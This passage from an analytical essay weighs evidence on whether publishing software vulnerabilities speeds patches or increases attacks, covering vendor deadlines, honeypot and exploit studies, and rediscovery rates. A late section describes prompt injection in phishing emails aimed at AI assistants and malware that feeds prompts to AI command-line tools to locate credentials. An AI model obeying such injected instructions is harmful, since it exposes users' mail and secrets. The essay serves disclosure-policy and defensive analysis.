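Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Disclosure by CERT/CC had a stronger effect than disclosure by others. Perhaps customers and journalists paid more attention to CERT/CC, which would raise the vendor's share of the losses, or CERT/CC may have picked flaws that vendors would have hurried to fix anyway.

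That second possibility is a problem for the whole study, because nobody assigned disclosure at random. Someone may publish a flaw immediately because attackers are already using it, which gives the vendor a good reason to hurry anyway. A coordinator may publish because the vendor has said a patch is almost ready. Either would make disclosure appear to speed up fixes more than it does.

Other features of the data could instead make publicity look less effective than it is. If finders keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first, private reporting will look more effective than it is. CERT/CC also had its 45-day deadline from October 2000, so many vendors in the "secret" group presumably expected publication soon. The study would then compare publication with the threat of publication, and understate the difference between publication and permanent secrecy.

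The 1,429 pairs also provide less evidence than one might expect from their number. In two thirds of them the flaw was public from the first day, so the estimate for secret flaws relies heavily on the remaining third. And the pairs aren't independent, since one well-publicised flaw can account for many of them.

Arora and colleagues checked their results against a second, public data set and found them consistent. In Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), Derek Jones used probably the same data set, since the economists had made his data available and it came from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. But when he simply plotted how long flaws stayed open, publicly disclosed flaws stayed open longer than privately disclosed ones. He suggested that finders report the most serious flaws privately and vendors deal with those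 first.

Jones then adjusted for severity, year and type of vendor with a Cox model, a standard way to compare rates when some flaws are still unpatched at the end of a study. He concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch on average, and later revised this to 63% using a better-fitting model. He estimated the difference at about 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones. This would make sense if vendors already hurry to patch severe flaws but need publicity to make them fix the rest promptly.

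The printed output seems to contradict this conclusion. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive faster. Jones describes his variable as 1 for private reports and 0 for public ones, and its averaged coefficient is positive. If that coding is right, vendors patched private flaws at a 35% higher rate, which agrees with his raw curves. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that private reports led to faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones only in 2003. He may have reversed the labels in his description, in which case his conclusion still holds. He also calls the quality of the first model very poor. Until somebody reruns the code, his regressions only weakly support the 2010 study, and the raw curves are a reason to be cautious about its estimate of 35 days saved.

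### What an announcement costs the vendor

The model predicts that publicity works only if it hurts the vendor. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) looked for that harm in share prices. They collected 146 announcements about the products of 18 listed companies from national newspapers and industry sources such as CERT/CC, covering just over five years. They then ran an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of the news with the movement investors would otherwise have expected.

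The average vendor lost about 0.63% of its market value, or $860 million, on the day a flaw was disclosed. It lost a further 0.8% if it had no patch ready. Losses were larger for severe flaws and for flaws that could expose confidential data. They were no larger when an outsider had found the flaw than when the vendor had.

A loss of 860 million dollars is a generous estimate of a vendor's usual incentive to fix flaws. It reflects very large companies, since a 0.63% fall equals 860 million dollars only for a company worth about 137 billion. The flaws were also unusually newsworthy, since they reached national newspapers, and a one-day fall doesn't show whether the loss lasted.

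The extra penalty for having no patch gives a vendor a reason to finish one before the announcement. It also gives the vendor a reason to block the announcement, which Telang and Wattal think helps explain why vendors were pushing for legal limits on disclosure.

Legislation, like publicity, can raise λ. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors patch faster when they face legislative pressure. A law that made vendors pay for their customers' losses would have the advantage of not revealing flaws to attackers. In the invented example, a vendor that bore all the losses from a secret flaw would ship a patch in 30 days without anyone publishing the flaw, and customers would lose 30,000 dollars, half as much as under permanent secrecy.

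### Deadlines and the threat of publication

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors. On 4 August 2010 it announced that vendors would have six months to fix each flaw, after which it might publish. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) used this change to measure the effect of threatening to publish, since the flaws stayed private while vendors worked on them.

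They compared 56 flaws that ZDI reported in an 87-day stretch beginning about nine months before the announcement with 81 flaws it reported in the first 87 days after. The share that stayed open for more than six months fell from 52% to 26%, and the median time fell from 190 days to 118. A difference that large in the six-month share would arise by chance about one time in a thousand.

This is better evidence than the 2010 study's, because ZDI changed the rule for every vendor on one day and didn't pick which flaws to put under pressure. But ZDI also applied the deadline to its backlog, so some flaws in the earlier group faced it too, which would make the effect look smaller. The records also stop on 30 April 2011, so a flaw from late October that got an extension could be missing from the later group, which would make the effect look larger. Only nine flaws in that group got a patch in the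 seventh month, so any missing flaws probably don't change the result much.

But the deadline also led ZDI to announce more flaws without a patch, from 1 in the earlier group to 12 in the later one. ZDI also had 172 unpublished flaws when it changed the rule, and it eventually announced 29 of them without a patch, 16 within days of the deadline. Some vendors evidently couldn't finish a patch in six months or didn't think it was worth the effort.

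McQueen and colleagues also looked at flaws shown at Pwn2Own, an annual contest in which hackers break into well-known products in front of an audience. The organisers keep the method private, and the publicity comes with no deadline for a fix. Of 15 such flaws from 2007 to 2010, vendors fixed ten within 83 days, and five of those within 20. The other five were still open after at least 310 days, including three after at least 676. The median for all 473 ZDI flaws in the study was 140 days. Embarrassment seems to lead to some very quick repairs, but a vendor can also wait until people forget.

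Those five flaws are a reason to doubt that announcing a flaw's existence would be enough by itself. Project Zero's early announcements include the date its deadline expires, so the vendor can't expect everyone to forget the flaw.

Project Zero has published more fix times than most, and they are short. Schoen (2022), a team member, counted 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019, 54 days for those reported in 2020 and 52 for 2021. Of the fixed flaws he analysed by vendor, 84% were fixed within the deadline, 10% within the 14-day extension and 5% after that. Linux developers averaged 25 days and Microsoft 83.

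Google's researchers had seen many fixes take more than six months when vendors set the timetable, so this looks like a large improvement. But Project Zero gives every vendor a deadline, so it has no comparison group. Schoen also warns that the numbers are small and that a change in what his colleagues study could move the averages. Project Zero's comparison within one product is a little more convincing. Over seven years, one vendor's responses to reports about the same target became 40% faster.

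Much of the delay that a deadline removes may be time spent waiting to release a finished fix. Schoen could see when developers of three open-source browsers finished a fix and when users received it. Developers of Google's Chrome took 5 days on average to publish a fix in their source code and another 25 to release it. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, the averages were 12 days and 61 days. He suspects that Microsoft's average is also slow because it releases updates monthly. Vendors can release more often under pressure, and another vendor began releasing updates twice as often in response to Project Zero's policy.

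More recent figures are mixed. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 37 fixed flaws that the team reported between June and December 2025. Vendors took 81 days on average to fix them, and more than 90 days for 13 of them. For the 57 flaws reported in 2026 and fixed by 3 November, the average was 48 days. That average will probably rise, because another 44 flaws were still open within their deadlines and Project Zero listed six more as overdue. Five of the six were in Google's Android and Pixel products, so even Google, which funds Project Zero, doesn't always meet the team's well-known deadline.

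A more basic problem with all these comparisons is that deadlines may only change which flaws vendors fix first. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. If a vendor moves its ten engineers to a flaw that someone is about to publish, other flaws wait longer. The data will then show a faster repair for the first flaw even if customers are no safer overall. McQueen and colleagues looked only at flaws handled by ZDI, so their result could partly reflect the same change in priorities. Google argues that if more researchers set deadlines, vendors will have to hire enough people to fix everything important, which may be true of companies that can afford to hire them.

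Patch times also do not measure whether the patches work. Google Project Zero has seen several first attempts at a fix that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability, and a vendor in a hurry might make more of these mistakes.

### More reports than people to fix them

In 2026 Anthropic tested the limits of this kind of pressure, largely by accident. It used its Claude models, chiefly Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and reported what they found to each project's maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, about one in eight.

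Anthropic's dashboard gives these counts but no average response time. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This seems much faster than Project Zero's experience, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported. Unpatched flaws have no repair time to average, so the two-week figure presumably describes the quickest repairs. The statistical methods in the 2010 study are designed partly to avoid this bias by including flaws that are still open.

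The one-in-eight repair rate is provisional because some reports were recent. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside firm checking them first, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company reduced several totals in November after finding that many reports duplicated its other findings.

Still, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Many are volunteers with no sales or share price to protect. In the model, publicity acts on λ, but C limits these maintainers, because they can't afford a faster repair. Money or ready-made patches would probably help them more than a deadline. Anthropic contrasts them with its business customers, who patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of its publicly available models, largely because they were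 fixing their own code.

Anthropic also has a 90-day deadline, but it didn't always publish on time. About three weeks after the dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic still hadn't disclosed after the deadline. The delay may have been kind to volunteers and their users. But if vendors learn that missing a deadline has no consequences, they have less reason to meet the next one. ZDI's deadline worked on vendors who could see that ZDI was publishing.

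### AI companies' own response times

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, so the dashboard measures how fast open-source maintainers respond to Anthropic. A separate policy covers most reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. None of these figures measure how quickly an AI company fixes its own agents.

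0DIN, a programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI models, publishes one of the few figures that come close to measuring how quickly vendors fix them. 0DIN's *Claude 4.5 Sonnet* lists 56 vulnerabilities from 22 researchers, with an average "time to disclosure" of 16 days. This figure doesn't measure how long fixes took, and it could be short whether the company had repaired all of the flaws or none. The automated reply that Barton-Cooper got from xAI is a single anecdote.

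Publicity would probably make large AI companies act faster, since they have customers and reputations to lose and can update a hosted agent without waiting for users to install the update. But the software studies measured how long vendors took to release patches that somebody already knew how to write. If nobody knows how to stop a type of prompt injection, a deadline might only get the company to block the reported message sooner, and this would appear as a success in a table of patch times.

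To tell whether publicity makes vendors fix flaws sooner, researchers would need to know when each report arrived, when the company replied, what it changed and when, and whether the finder had threatened to publish. Even for ordinary software, vendors rarely release these dates. For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open, machine-readable records of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found dated evidence of a patch for 15.7% of them. They found no date on which a vendor received or acknowledged a report, so they couldn't calculate any vendor's response time. An AI company could publish when it received and acknowledged each report without telling attackers how the flaws work.

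## Whether publication leads to more attacks

Four studies have used records from real and decoy computers to test whether publishing a flaw leads to more attacks. They give fairly good evidence that publication makes attacks happen sooner, but much weaker evidence that it increases the total number.

### How large an increase would matter

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimate an expected patch time of 28 days for a flaw that is public from the start and 63 days for one that stays secret. Suppose the daily harm to customers is constant in each case and stops when the patch ships. Publishing at once then does less total harm than never publishing only if the flaw does less than 2.25 (63/28) times as much harm per day when public as when secret.

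Now suppose the finder warns the vendor privately, publishes on day 10, and gets a patch 28 days later, on day 38. Customers lose 10s + 28p, which is less than 63s only if p is below 53s/28, or about 1.9s. A short warning looks worse than none here because this version assumes the vendor does no work on the patch during the first ten days. If its engineers work as hard before publication as after it, the patch still ships on day 28, and publication can raise the daily harm much further before secrecy becomes the better choice.

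| What happens | Harm before the patch | Better than secrecy if p/s is below |
|---|---|---|
| Finder publishes at once | 28p | 2.25 |
| Finder publishes on day 10, and the vendor starts work then | 10s + 28p | 1.9 |
| Finder publishes on day 10, and the vendor has worked since day 0 | 10s + 18p | 2.9 |

The biggest omission is the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation, when harm continues. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) reports that organisations take about a month to fix half of their affected machines and about five months to fix 80%. The patch gap wouldn't affect the comparison if customers lost the same amount during it under both policies, but early publication gives attackers time to perfect their tools before the patch arrives. If that added the equivalent of ten more days of public harm, the limit for immediate publication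 would fall from 2.25 to 63/38, or about 1.7. On the other hand, a public warning lets users switch off the vulnerable feature and may persuade them to install the patch sooner.

The example also assumes the same harm every day, though attacks usually build up and then die away. It leaves out any other flaws that the vendor neglects while hurrying to fix this one.

### Decoy computers in 2002 and 2003

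Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to measure directly how attack frequency differs between secret and public flaws. They used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. The recordings cover nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and searched the traffic for each one's signature, a pattern that identifies an attack on that flaw. Because the traffic was recorded, they could recognise attacks made while a flaw was still secret.

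On average, each honeypot received 0.55 attacks a day on a secret flaw, 0.45 on a published flaw without a patch and 0.07 on a patched one. Attackers apparently used secret flaws slightly more than published, unpatched ones. But these averages compare different flaws, and attackers used only 44 of the 328, so a few popular flaws dominate the results.

To get around this, the researchers compared the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next with the change in attacks on secret flaws over the same time. They report that publication adds 0.74 attacks per honeypot per day. That figure appears to be wrong, because attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation enters this as a rise. Correcting that and some smaller mistakes reduces the effect to about 0.27. All of the remaining effect comes from the first five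 days of recording, when secret flaws happened to attract 2.38 attacks a day, far more than at any later time.

A regression that compares each flaw with itself over time gives a smaller effect, with 0.11 more attacks a day after publication and another 0.17 after a patch. If a secret flaw normally receives 0.55 attacks a day, the first increase makes p about 1.2 times s, and the two together make it about 1.5 times s. Both ratios are below the break-even point of 2.25. The uncorrected increase of 0.74 would make the ratio about 2.3, just above that point.

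The researchers preferred a third method, a Tobit model, which accounts for the many flaws that nobody attacked. It gives a much larger effect, but it also predicts about 35 attacks per honeypot per day a year after publication, whereas the actual average for published flaws was 0.45. With only 44 attacked flaws, there are probably too few data to tell whether the true effect is above or below the break-even point.

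Arora and colleagues also note that they counted attempted attacks and had no data on damage. Honeypots attract indiscriminate attacks but miss those aimed at a particular company.

### Eighteen flaws that attackers found first

Rauch claimed that attackers often hold an exploit for months or years before anyone tells the vendor. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) found good evidence that this happens. They define a zero-day attack as one that exploits a vulnerability before its public disclosure.

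The researchers had records from 11 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the antivirus company Symantec. They began with publicly known vulnerabilities and looked up which viruses and worms exploited each one. They then identified the malware's files and searched four years of download records for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the vulnerability became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

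They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used them for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. The true average may be longer because the download records began only in February 2008.

This is evidence against the view that secrecy keeps flaws from attackers, but most of these attacks were small. Fifteen of the 18 reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. An attacker with a secret exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, because a large attack is more likely to reveal it.

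Bilge and Dumitras report that the volume of attacks rose up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. However, they counted new malware variants, meaning distinct malicious files, which rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Malware authors often repackage one program many times so that antivirus software won't recognise it, and each copy counts as new. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase, and they are probably right. But the number of files is a poor measure of harm. The Conficker worm, for example, infected about 370,000 machines before the flaw it used became public.

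The sample also makes publication look more dangerous than it would be for most flaws. Attackers had already used exploits for all 18 successfully, and other criminals could copy them. When only the researcher who found a flaw knows about it, criminals have no exploit to copy. The method also starts from malware that Symantec had identified and named, so it would tend to miss a flaw that attackers abandoned as soon as it became public. The hundred-thousandfold increase is therefore a poor estimate of p divided by s for the flaw in the invented email agent.

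### Full disclosure and limited disclosure compared

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared full disclosure with limited disclosure, which means telling the vendor or security companies first. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for known attack patterns.

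Under full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. But attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham argue that attackers give up on a flaw when exploiting it stops working, so defenders had presumably protected themselves earlier under full disclosure. They conclude only that full disclosure involves a trade-off, not that limited disclosure is better.

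The same number of attacks can do more harm if they happen earlier, when more machines are vulnerable. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts against machines chosen at random. About 900 will succeed if 90% of the machines are vulnerable, but only about 400 will succeed two months later if that share has fallen to 40%. Earlier attacks are therefore worse unless full disclosure speeds up repairs enough to compensate. The alerts don't show how many attempts succeeded.

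The study also found a larger effect when many vulnerabilities became public at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately strike when security staff are busy. If so, publishing amid many other reports does more harm than publishing in a quiet month.

As in the patch-time study, disclosure was not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, an intrusion detection system raises an alert only once it has a signature for the attack. If publishing the details helped security companies write signatures sooner, some of the attacks that seemed to happen earlier were only detected earlier.

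The comparison also can't settle whether some details should stay private forever, because the flaws in both groups eventually became public.

### Exploit code released before a patch

Kenna Security, which helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to study the effects of publishing exploit code. More than 18,000 vulnerabilities from 2019 appear in CVE, the main public list, and by June 2020 there was evidence that attackers had tried to use 473 of them. Attacks came an average of 47 days earlier when someone released exploit code before the patch than when the patch came first. Organisations didn't repair their systems any faster when the exploit code came first, and may have been slower.

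Early exploit code could increase recorded attacks by helping attackers, or by helping security companies write signatures that detect attacks that would have happened anyway. Kenna Security tested the second explanation in *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, using almost 60,000 vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2020. Signatures actually arrived later when exploit code came before the patch. Less than 0.2% of all recorded attacks fell on the day a signature first became available, so there was no large backlog of undetected attacks.

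The new data also raised the shift from 47 days to 98. Kenna advises readers not to take either number too seriously, because the gap between the two groups keeps growing and a longer study will always produce a larger average. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws for which exploit code came first, compared with 53 days for the others. This undermines the claim that early exploit code makes users hurry. It is much weaker evidence about vendors, because Kenna measured when organisations applied a fix, not how long the vendor took to write it.

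Kenna says it ruled out every other hypothesis that might explain the shift, but its tests don't address the effect of patch timing. Both volumes count the days from the release of the patch. Two flaws could each have exploit code on day 30 and a first attack on day 60, with one patched on day 10 and the other on day 50. Measured from the patch, attackers took 50 days to use the first flaw and only 10 to use the second. Only the second flaw's exploit code came out before its patch, so early code seems to have brought the attack forward by 40 days, even though only the patch dates differed. Some of the 47 or 98 days probably comes from this effect.

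A second comparison in the same study avoids this problem. Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code attracted almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, the ratio was nearly 30 to one. But the published code may not explain the difference, because a serious weakness in a popular product will attract both exploit writers and attackers, even if the attackers never read what researchers publish.

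A better test would compare attacks on the same flaw before and after someone releases exploit code. The first report in the series, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, says that detected attacks increase fivefold when exploit code is released. Analysts at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, studied 138 exploited vulnerabilities from 2023 and found no consistent correlation between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Both results could be true if releasing code increases the number of attacks but doesn't determine when the first one happens. Kenna's case against early release is therefore plausible, but its figures probably overstate the effect.

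### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies' main results range from no change in the volume of attacks to a 100,000-fold increase, mostly because the researchers looked at different sets of flaws. Bilge and Dumitras studied flaws that attackers were already using, and the 47-day figure covers only flaws that attackers used at some point. Most flaws are never exploited. In Kenna's larger data set, sensors detected exploitation of only 3.7% of published vulnerabilities. The proportion was about one in five where exploit code was public and about one in 40 where it wasn't.

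Even exploited flaws usually affect few organisations. For each of three quarters of Kenna's 473 flaws, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks within six months of publication, while for the most widely attacked flaw, one in three did. A finder who publishes will therefore probably cause no attacks, but has a small chance of causing a great many. An average over all flaws is little help in deciding whether to publish one that looks unusually dangerous.

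Patches explain much of the rest. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed and work out what the flaw was. In the honeypot study, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was released with the announcement, and 40 days after when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues infer that the patch itself helps attackers build their tools. They also found that patching a previously secret flaw led to a burst of attacks, which then died down.

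Coordinated disclosure only delays attackers from learning about a flaw until the patch is out, when they can learn about it from the patch even if the finder stays silent. Full disclosure mostly adds attacks in the weeks before the patch. This would explain why Mitra and Ransbotham found earlier attacks but a similar total.

It also suggests that a finder should hold back the exploit for a while after the patch is released, because users are slow to install patches. Kenna recommends this and praises Project Zero's 30-day delay. The delay can't protect users from attackers who can study the patch themselves, but it stops the finder from giving a working exploit to attackers who can't.

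### Time-to-exploit figures

More recent statistics suggest that attackers no longer wait for a patch or an announcement. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's estimate that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability fell to −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the vendor released a patch. The figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If attackers usually exploit flaws before a patch is released, keeping a flaw secret until then would seem to protect nobody.

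That conclusion doesn't follow, because the average includes only flaws that attackers used. If a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it and nobody ever attacks it, secrecy has worked perfectly and the flaw never enters the figures. Such flaws are the great majority. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2025, equal to 0.8% of the number disclosed. (Kenna's 3.7% is higher partly because its sensors also record failed attempts.)

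In Mandiant's 2023 data, attackers used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws before a patch existed. That count is better evidence that early attacks are common among exploited flaws than the mean of −7 days, because one very early attack can make a mean negative. For example, if attackers first used nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would be −7 days even though nine of the ten flaws were patched before they were attacked.

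The figure also doesn't show how the attackers learned of the flaw. If someone published the details two weeks before the patch and criminals used them a week later, the time to exploit would be −7 days, but it could also be −7 days if an attacker found the flaw alone. Supporters and opponents of full disclosure could therefore cite the figure equally easily.

Recent years also look worse than they are because some attacks haven't happened yet. StackHawk (2026), a security company, acknowledges that nobody can yet count a flaw disclosed this spring that attackers first use in 2029. This bias can pull a mean below zero, although StackHawk argues that it "can only pull a number toward zero". If attackers first use an eleventh flaw two years after its patch, the mean in the example above goes from −7 to +60 days.

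Rapid7 instead measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median was 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5 the year before, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. These numbers are positive partly because officials can list a flaw only after learning of an attack. Like Mandiant's figures, though, they show the time getting shorter.

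The dates are often uncertain. Victims rarely reveal when an attack began, or they give only the month or quarter, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes in its account of the 2023 figures. An error of a few weeks matters a great deal when the result is −7 days.

Jericho (2026) criticizes a similar statistic more thoroughly in *Zero Day Clock*. The website of that name shows the average time to exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. Jericho, who maintains a commercial vulnerability database, noticed that the site defines this measure in two ways. One ends with a confirmed attack and the other with the availability of an exploit, which may come much earlier or later. The site also starts counting when a flaw appears in CVE, which can be years after somebody first disclosed it. Few people systematically recorded attacks in 2018, so the early years aren't comparable with the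 recent ones.

The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while Jericho's database has 89. Jericho has a commercial interest in showing that the database is better, but the size of the gap shows how much the count depends on definitions and dates. The criticism doesn't apply directly to Mandiant, which can draw on its own investigations. But the change in record-keeping could affect any comparison with 2018, and the fall from 63 days to −7 probably exaggerates how much attackers have changed.

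### Attacks that follow published exploits for AI agents

All four studies concern conventional software. For AI agents, there is evidence that criminals attempt some of the attacks that researchers describe. Barracuda found phishing emails that attempted prompt injection by including instructions aimed at AI assistants, but this doesn't establish whether the senders learned the technique from published research or thought of it themselves.

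Kutscher also describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and other credentials. It looked for AI command-line tools on the machines it had infected and gave them prepared prompts to search for configuration files. The attackers had already broken in, so they didn't need a published flaw in the AI tools. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were a direct result of AI, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and systemic failures. But Mandiant investigates intrusions that somebody has noticed. If an email agent quietly forwarded one customer's correspondence to a stranger, the customer might never find out, and so would have no reason to hire an investigator.

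To measure how publication affects attacks, someone would have to count attempts before and after it. The vendor of a hosted agent could do this if it keeps records of what the agent reads. Like the honeypot researchers, it could search its old records for earlier uses of a newly published attack. But it would miss reworded versions, and it would have to search its customers' mail. A researcher could avoid this privacy problem by setting up decoy mailboxes, each connected to an agent, making their addresses easy to find, and recording which injected instructions arrive and when.

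Until someone does this, the software studies offer only a rough guide. In the honeypot study, attackers took 40 days on average to use a flaw that had no patch. A published prompt injection may need no preparation, so harm could rise on the first day. But the vendor can also block the published message quickly, and a hosted agent has no patch gap. If publication led the vendor to block the message in two days instead of 30, publishing would do less total harm than not publishing, as long as it multiplied the daily harm by less than 15.

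This calculation works for a single message but not for the weakness behind it. If the vendor can't stop prompt injection in general, no patch ends the harm under either policy. Publication then can't offset extra attacks by speeding up the patch, so it reduces harm only if p is lower than s. That could happen if a warning led enough customers to take away the agent's permission to send mail.

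## How long a flaw stays secret, and how long to wait before publishing

A finder who keeps a flaw secret for 90 days is betting that no attacker will find it before the vendor fixes it. The odds depend on how often flaws are rediscovered. Studies published up to 2017 mostly found that between 6% and 22% of flaws are rediscovered within a year. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines because they believe AI models have made rediscovery much more common, though neither gave a figure.

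### Whether to report a flaw at all

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether a researcher who finds a flaw should tell anyone. Suppose attackers do harm C_pub after the flaw and its patch become public, because users are slow to install the patch. If an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it quietly, that adds C_priv. Reporting the flaw costs C_pub for certain. Staying silent costs nothing if nobody finds the flaw again, and both amounts if an attacker does. If p is the probability of rediscovery, reporting is better only if:

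p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if public attacks would cost $100,000 and quiet ones $25,000, p has to be above 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them during its life, the chance that they find any particular one is 5%. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, but if there are few, the rate of discovery should fall as people find them. Rescorla looked for such a decline in the records of four operating systems and found no clear sign of one. Programs might therefore contain so many flaws that p is close to zero.

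When Rescorla pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, he did see the rate of discovery decline. He gives the half-life of a flaw as both 2.5 years and about 3.5, and his fitted curve implies 2.8. On that curve, people find about 22% of the remaining flaws each year, which is as high as any of the later yearly estimates. He still doubted that reporting was worthwhile, because harm that comes years later counts for less than harm today. If society discounts future harm by 3% a year, silence is better unless a flaw does at least 12% more damage when attackers find it first. Rescorla thought that much extra damage unlikely, since attackers who use a secret flaw widely tend to get caught. Bilge and Dumitras later found that most zero-day attacks reached few computers, which supports his view.

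Rescorla's conclusion is much weaker for an AI agent that runs on its vendor's servers. He acknowledges that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. An AI company can often do that, in which case C_pub may be close to zero and a private report is worthwhile even if rediscovery is rare.

Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for actual cases of rediscovery. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited the people who reported 182 flaws. For 14 of these flaws (7.7%), Ozment confirmed that two or three people had found the flaw independently, either from their published reports or by asking them. The true share is probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and attackers don't report the flaws they find.

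The 7.7% figure covers only the time Microsoft took to release a patch, usually less than three months, so it is not a yearly rate. If patches typically took three months and the rate was constant, 7.7% would be equivalent to about 27% a year.

### Two estimates from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, found much less rediscovery. It examined a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public patch. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of these flaws in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

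In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a vendor. Nearly all of the 2,679 flaws they studied were of high or critical severity.

| Product | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

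Within three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. These figures are 11 and 23 times RAND's 90-day figure.

Much of the gap probably exists because the two studies looked at different flaws. RAND's group chose flaws that were useful for breaking into computers, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different methods. Herr and colleagues counted any serious flaw that two parties reported, even if one of them was Google's automated testing system. RAND's number would be more useful to an intelligence agency deciding whether to keep an exploit, and Herr and colleagues' number to a researcher who has just reported a browser flaw.

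RAND's yearly figure of 5.76% may also be too low as a general guide. A quarter of its exploits lasted no more than about 18 months, which implies that about 17% a year stopped being secret early on, though some of these may have been flaws that their own finders published. But 5.76% is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, so it shouldn't be treated as a ceiling.

Herr and colleagues' first version counted some duplicates in which the same person, or Google's testing system, had reported a flaw twice. Their correction removed these, which lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

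More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, perhaps because people are drawn to the same part of a program at the same time. For example, Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. But the data probably overstate the share of rediscoveries that happen this quickly. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out, so later rediscoveries are missing from the records. The total number of recorded rediscoveries is therefore also too low.

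### What a constant rate would mean

If a share *a* of secret flaws is rediscovered each year at a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery within *d* days is 1 − (1 − a)^(d/365). The table compares three rates.

| Private period | 20% a year | A third in 90 days | 50% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1% | 6% | 28% |
| 30 days | 2% | 13% | 50% |
| 45 days | 3% | 18% | 65% |
| 60 days | 4% | 24% | 75% |
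| 90 days | 5% | 33% | 88% |

The first rate is close to the highest estimate from 2017. The middle rate is based on a software developer's informal estimate from 2026, with an assumed period of 90 days. The last rate is an assumption, chosen to show the effect of very fast rediscovery.

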